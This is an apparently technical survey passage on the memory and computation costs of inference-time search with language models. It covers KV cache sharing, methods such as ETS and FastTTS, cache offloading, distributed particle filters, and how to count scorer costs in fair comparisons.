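The messages between generator and scorer are small. If each of 64 candidates has grown by 200 tokens since the last pause, the new text takes up 51 kilobytes at four bytes per token, and the 64 scores that come back take up 256 bytes.

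The KV cache is far larger. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores eight key vectors and eight value vectors of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, this comes to

32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 128 KiB per token

Storing a separate cache for each of 64 candidates of 2,000 tokens takes 15.6 GiB in total, slightly more than the model's weights. The scorer can't use these caches because the stored numbers depend on the weights of the model that computed them. It has to process the text and build its own.

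When a search duplicates a candidate, each copy needs the candidate's KV cache. A simple program copies the whole cache, which is 188 MiB for a candidate of 1,500 tokens. Modern serving software stores the cache in pages and keeps a list of pages for each candidate. To duplicate a candidate, it copies the list and records that another candidate uses each page. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* uses this method for resampling. In its system, a small model drafts text for several particles, and a larger model's probabilities set their weights. With eight particles and 16 drafted tokens per round, page sharing reduced the KV cache by 72.3 percent.

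The saving depends on how much text the candidates have in common. For the 64 candidates above:

| Opening tokens shared by all 64 | Tokens to store | KV cache (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128,000 | 15.6 |
| 200 | 115,400 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 65,000 | 7.9 |
| 1,500 | 33,500 | 4.1 |

Sharing only a 200-token prompt saves little. The large savings come when all the candidates descend from one long partial answer.

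*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how much time resampling adds to best-of-N with four candidates and no separate scorer. Resampling raised the time per GSM8K problem from 6.18 to 6.31 seconds. Masked diffusion models normally work without an ordinary KV cache, so the increase probably doesn't include the time needed to copy one.

### Trading variety for memory

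A search that keeps varied candidates needs much more memory than one that collapses onto a single line of reasoning. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ETS*, using a 34-billion-parameter generator and a process reward model (PRM) of the same size. At a width of 256, beam search, diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) and REBASE needed similar numbers of operations and model calls, but REBASE took much longer to run because its candidates shared less of their cache.

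Ordinary attention code may read a shared page separately for each candidate, and reading it only once requires special code. Even without that code, sharing makes the cache smaller, which lets more candidates run at once and keeps the system from deleting text that it would later have to process again.

Their method, ETS, starts from REBASE's weights and chooses the set of candidates that maximises

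share of the total weight kept − λ_b × share of the tree kept + λ_d × share of the meanings kept

The tree has one node for each distinct step, so candidates with a common beginning share nodes. To compare the meanings of the candidates' latest steps, ETS uses a small language model to convert each step into a vector, then groups similar vectors.

Suppose candidate A has weight 2, and B and C have weight 1 each. A and C share four steps and differ in the fifth. B shares none of its five steps with them, so the tree has 11 nodes. The latest steps of A and B mean the same thing, so the three candidates have two distinct meanings. With λ_b = λ_d = 1, keeping all three scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Dropping B scores 0.75 − 6/11 + 1 = 1.20, so ETS drops it. If B's latest step had a distinct meaning, dropping B would score only 0.75 − 6/11 + 2/3 = 0.87, and ETS would keep it.

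ETS then divides the full number of extensions among the remaining candidates. These are the results on MATH-500 with the 34B generator:

| Width | REBASE (% right) | ETS (% right) | Reduction in KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 1.2 times |
| 64 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 1.5 times |
| 256 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 1.8 times |

At width 256, ETS handled 1.4 times as many problems in the same time. This speedup is smaller than the reduction in memory, probably because the system still has to read the generator's weights and score every step. The memory reduction also varies. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the cache shrank by a factor of only 1.3 at the same width. Hooper and colleagues chose the largest λ_b that lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. A user would need a separate set of problems with known answers to choose it this way.

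### How much computation a scorer needs

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, not counting attention. A generator with 1.5 billion parameters needs 3 billion operations per token, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM needs 14 billion. If the PRM reads every generated token once, scoring takes about 4.7 times as many operations as generation.

The PRM has to keep its own KV cache between pauses to read each token only once. Without one, it rereads the prompt and the whole partial answer at each pause. Over ten equal steps, it reads a tenth of the answer, then two tenths, and so on, for a total of 5.5 times the answer's length. Scoring then takes 5.5 × 4.7, or about 26, times as many operations as writing.

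The difference in time is smaller, because the PRM can process all the new tokens in one pass while the generator produces them one at a time. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can read roughly 3 trillion bytes and perform roughly 900 trillion operations per second. At that speed, reading the generator's 3 gigabytes of weights takes one millisecond per token, so generating 1,000 tokens takes one second. Up to about 300 candidates can share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit. The PRM reaches that limit with far fewer candidates, because it processes 100 new tokens per candidate at every pause.

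| Candidates | Writing (seconds) | Scoring, each token read once (seconds) | Scoring, whole text reread at ten pauses (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 26 |

These figures are idealised, because real chips don't reach their peak speeds and reading the KV cache slows the generator. But they show why a scorer that adds almost no time with a few candidates can take most of the time with many. On a busy server, other users' requests already fill the batch, so the ratio of operations is a better guide to the ratio of times.

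Extra candidates can add relatively little running time when there is no separate scorer. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) used a particle filter that takes its weights from the generator's own probabilities. With two 7-billion-parameter models, the filter took 1.46 and 1.61 times as long as generating one ordinary answer.

Phones also have spare capacity for extra candidates. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a phone chip whose matrix unit works on blocks of 32 rows. Generating one answer uses only one row, so the other 31 could hold more candidates. But other parts of the calculation, such as softmax, run on much slower units and can become the bottleneck.

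### One chip or two

When the generator and scorer share a chip, they compete for memory, and each scoring pass interrupts generation. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* uses this arrangement on an 80-gigabyte chip. Speculation increases the competition for memory because the extra candidates also need cache space.

Hooper and colleagues gave each model its own chip. This avoids the competition for memory, and the link between the chips carries only text and scores. But if the system handles one question at a time, each chip is idle while the other works. In the eight-candidate example, writing and scoring take 1.12 seconds in all, and the search would occupy both chips for that time. It would use twice as much chip time as on one chip and finish no sooner. If the system handles several questions at once, a chip can work on another question instead of waiting.

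Memory is most limited on a home computer. FastTTS, which Chen and colleagues called FlashTTS in the first version of their paper, runs both models on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. One of their tests pairs a 1.5B generator with a 7B scorer based on Mistral, and the weights take about 18 gigabytes. For 64 candidates of 2,000 tokens that share no text, the generator's cache would need another 3.4 GiB and the scorer's 15.6 GiB. The card can't hold all of this, so the system has to select what to delete and recompute.

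FastTTS gives most of the cache memory to the generator. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the scorer reached 80 percent of its top speed with less than 1 gigabyte of cache, while the generator needed five to ten times as much to do the same. FastTTS tries every batch size for the scorer, gives the remaining memory to the generator, and picks the split with the lowest predicted total time. If memory is very short, it can also move the idle model's cache to the computer's main memory.

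The order in which candidates run also affects how often the system must load or compute their parents' text. Suppose two parents, P and Q, each have a 1,000-token text and two extensions of 100 tokens, and the cache holds 1,300 tokens. If the system runs both extensions of P and then both of Q, it loads or computes a parent's text twice in total. If it alternates between P and Q, it does so four times, because only one parent fits in the cache at a time. FastTTS therefore runs candidates with the same parent together.

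FastTTS also writes ahead for candidates that finish a step early, as in the speculative methods described earlier. If this completes a candidate's next step, FastTTS sends both steps to the scorer together, so the scorer doesn't have to load the earlier text again. This was the main reason scoring time fell by 75 to 85 percent on average.

Chen and colleagues compared FastTTS with an ordinary search built on vLLM, a widely used serving program. With 8 to 512 candidates, FastTTS cut the time to complete an answer by 38 to 68 percent on average. Its speed (average answer length divided by average completion time) was 1.2 to 5.4 times that of the ordinary search, with an average of 2.2. With only 1.5 gigabytes for caches, reordering the candidates raised the speed by 58 percent, and adding the uneven memory split brought the gain to 145 percent. These tests ran one question at a time, so they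 don't show how much FastTTS would help a busy server.

The same tests support the estimate that scoring adds substantial time when there are many candidates. With the 1.5B generator and 7B scorer, scoring a large number of candidates took nearly as long as generating them.

### When the cache doesn't fit on the chip

If part of the cache doesn't fit, a system can store it in the computer's main memory, but then has to bring it back over a much slower connection. At 16 gigabytes per second, moving the 15.6 GiB from the first example takes about a second. A common method, layer-wise offloading, loads the stored data one layer at a time and repeats this for every new token.

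Wang, Shiao and Yang found that with many candidates, waiting for data transfers took up about 85 percent of the running time on a 24-gigabyte GPU (*Locality-Aware Beam Scheduling for Efficient Test-Time Compute with a Consumer-grade GPU*, MLSys 2026).

Changing the order of the work reduces data movement. The system loads a group of candidates, generates the whole next step for them, and only then loads another group. With steps of 100 tokens, each cache moves once per step instead of 100 times. Candidates in a group share a parent, so their shared text moves once per group, which more than halves the remaining traffic.

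Larger groups can reduce the number of rounds, but they leave less room to load the next candidates in advance. If the card has room for six of 14 candidates, groups of 6, 6 and 2 take three rounds, but the full groups leave no space for loading. Groups of 4, 5 and 5 also take three rounds and leave room to load one or two candidates while the card extends the current group.

Together, these changes reduced the volume of data transferred by more than 95 percent and cut waiting to less than 15 percent of the running time. The search ran 3.4 to 9.7 times as fast as with layer-wise offloading. The problem is less severe for many newer models. Llama-2-7B, one of the three models tested, caches 512 KiB per token, four times as much as Llama-3.1-8B, so its cache exceeds the card's memory much sooner.

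### Candidates on several machines

Suppose several machines each hold a copy of the generator and some of the candidates. Standard resampling needs every candidate's weight, which is only a few bytes. Moving a selected candidate to another machine takes longer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 1,500-token cache is 197 megabytes, which takes about 16 milliseconds to send over a link that carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. The sender can instead transmit the text, about 6 kilobytes, and let the receiver rebuild the cache. Rebuilding takes 24 trillion operations, or 60 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations per second.

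The simplest way to avoid this traffic is to run a separate particle filter on each machine. *A simple scheme for the parallelization of particle filters* (2014) finds that this shortens the running time and, with enough particles, performs as well as one central filter.

Small groups can waste computation, though. The four candidates from earlier had values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first two are on one machine and the other two are on another, separate filters give each pair's descendants half of the places, so half of the computation goes to the pair with 19 percent of the weight. A central filter would give that pair's descendants 19 percent of the places on average. The final draw can correct for the equal split by choosing between machines according to their total weights, but it can't recover the wasted computation.

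Statisticians have developed several compromises. In *A proof of uniform convergence over time for a distributed particle filter* (2015), neighbouring machines exchange a few particles at fixed intervals. In *Parallelising Particle Filters with Butterfly Interactions* (2018), pairs of machines exchange a single weight for each group at every stage, instead of the weights of all its particles. The island particle filter also resamples whole groups. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) recommends resampling groups only when necessary, because it means copying every particle in a group from one machine to another. With language models, copying a group of 16 candidates of 1,500 tokens each would move 3.1 gigabytes of cache if the candidates shared no text.

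Measurements of this traffic for language models are hard to find. In the test of parallel filters described earlier, Puri and colleagues measured accuracy but not the amount of data moved.

### Scoring at every token

A token-level classifier has a different cost problem, because it has to compare many possible next tokens at each position. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) reduces the work by keeping the scorer's cache, so that the scorer reads only the candidate token and not the text before it. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) and *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) go further, with scorers that read the text once and output a score for every possible next token. The saving is large for a 100-token text with 200 candidates at each position, the number that FUDGE considers:

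| Scorer | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Rereads the text for every candidate | 1,010,000 |
| Keeps its cache and reads only each candidate token | 20,000 |
| Scores all next tokens in one pass | 100 |

If the classifier has 0.1 billion parameters and the generator has 1.5 billion, the second method takes about 13 times as many operations as writing the text, and the third takes 7 percent as many as writing the text.

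But even the third method has to run the scorer once per token, so it can't process many tokens in one pass, as a PRM does. On the chip described above, reading the small classifier's weights adds about 0.07 milliseconds to each one-millisecond round. A 7B scorer would add 4.7 milliseconds and make generation take nearly six times as long.

### What a fair comparison has to count

Papers often report a search's budget as the number of answers generated, which leaves out the scorer's computation. A fair comparison includes every token that the generator or scorer processes, even in text that the search later discards. It also includes running time and memory use on the same hardware, because Hooper and colleagues found that searches with similar numbers of operations can take very different amounts of time.

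Puri and colleagues' best-known results use this kind of budget. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B surpasses GPT-4o with four answers, and they acknowledge that running a reward model often adds considerable delay. Their reward model has 7 billion parameters. If it reads each token once, generating and scoring the four answers takes about as many operations as generating 23 answers from the 1.5B model without scoring. If it rereads the text so far at each of ten pauses, the equivalent is about 107 answers.

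The same calculation can be applied to their MATH-500 results with 32 answers, assuming that all the answers have the same length:

| Generator and method | Operations, in ordinary 1.5B answers | % right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, majority voting | 32 | 79.6 |
| 1.5B, weighted best-of-N | 181 | 82.6 |
| 1.5B, particle filter, each token scored once | 181 | 84.6 |
| 1.5B, particle filter, text reread at ten pauses | 853 | 84.6 |
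| 7B, majority voting | 149 | 84.0 |

The particle filter still beats weighted best-of-N if the PRM keeps its cache, since both methods then need the same number of operations. But its advantage over a larger generator almost disappears, because a plain vote among answers from the 7B model was nearly as accurate, took fewer operations, and needed no scorer in memory. The claim that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times better than DVTS is less affected, because both methods call the same PRM at every pause.

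Wang and colleagues' estimate that scoring takes less than 1 percent of the computation seems much too low. Their scorer has 1.5 billion parameters, the same as their smallest generator, so reading every token once takes about as many operations as writing it with that generator. The share can be below 1 percent only if the estimate counts just a few tokens per answer, such as the last token of each block.

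With the smallest generator, scoring roughly doubles the number of operations, so guided search saves computation over majority voting only if it reaches the same accuracy with fewer than half as many generated tokens. With the 14B generator, scoring adds only about 11 percent. Scoring changes the comparison with weighted voting little, because that method also runs the scorer once over every answer.
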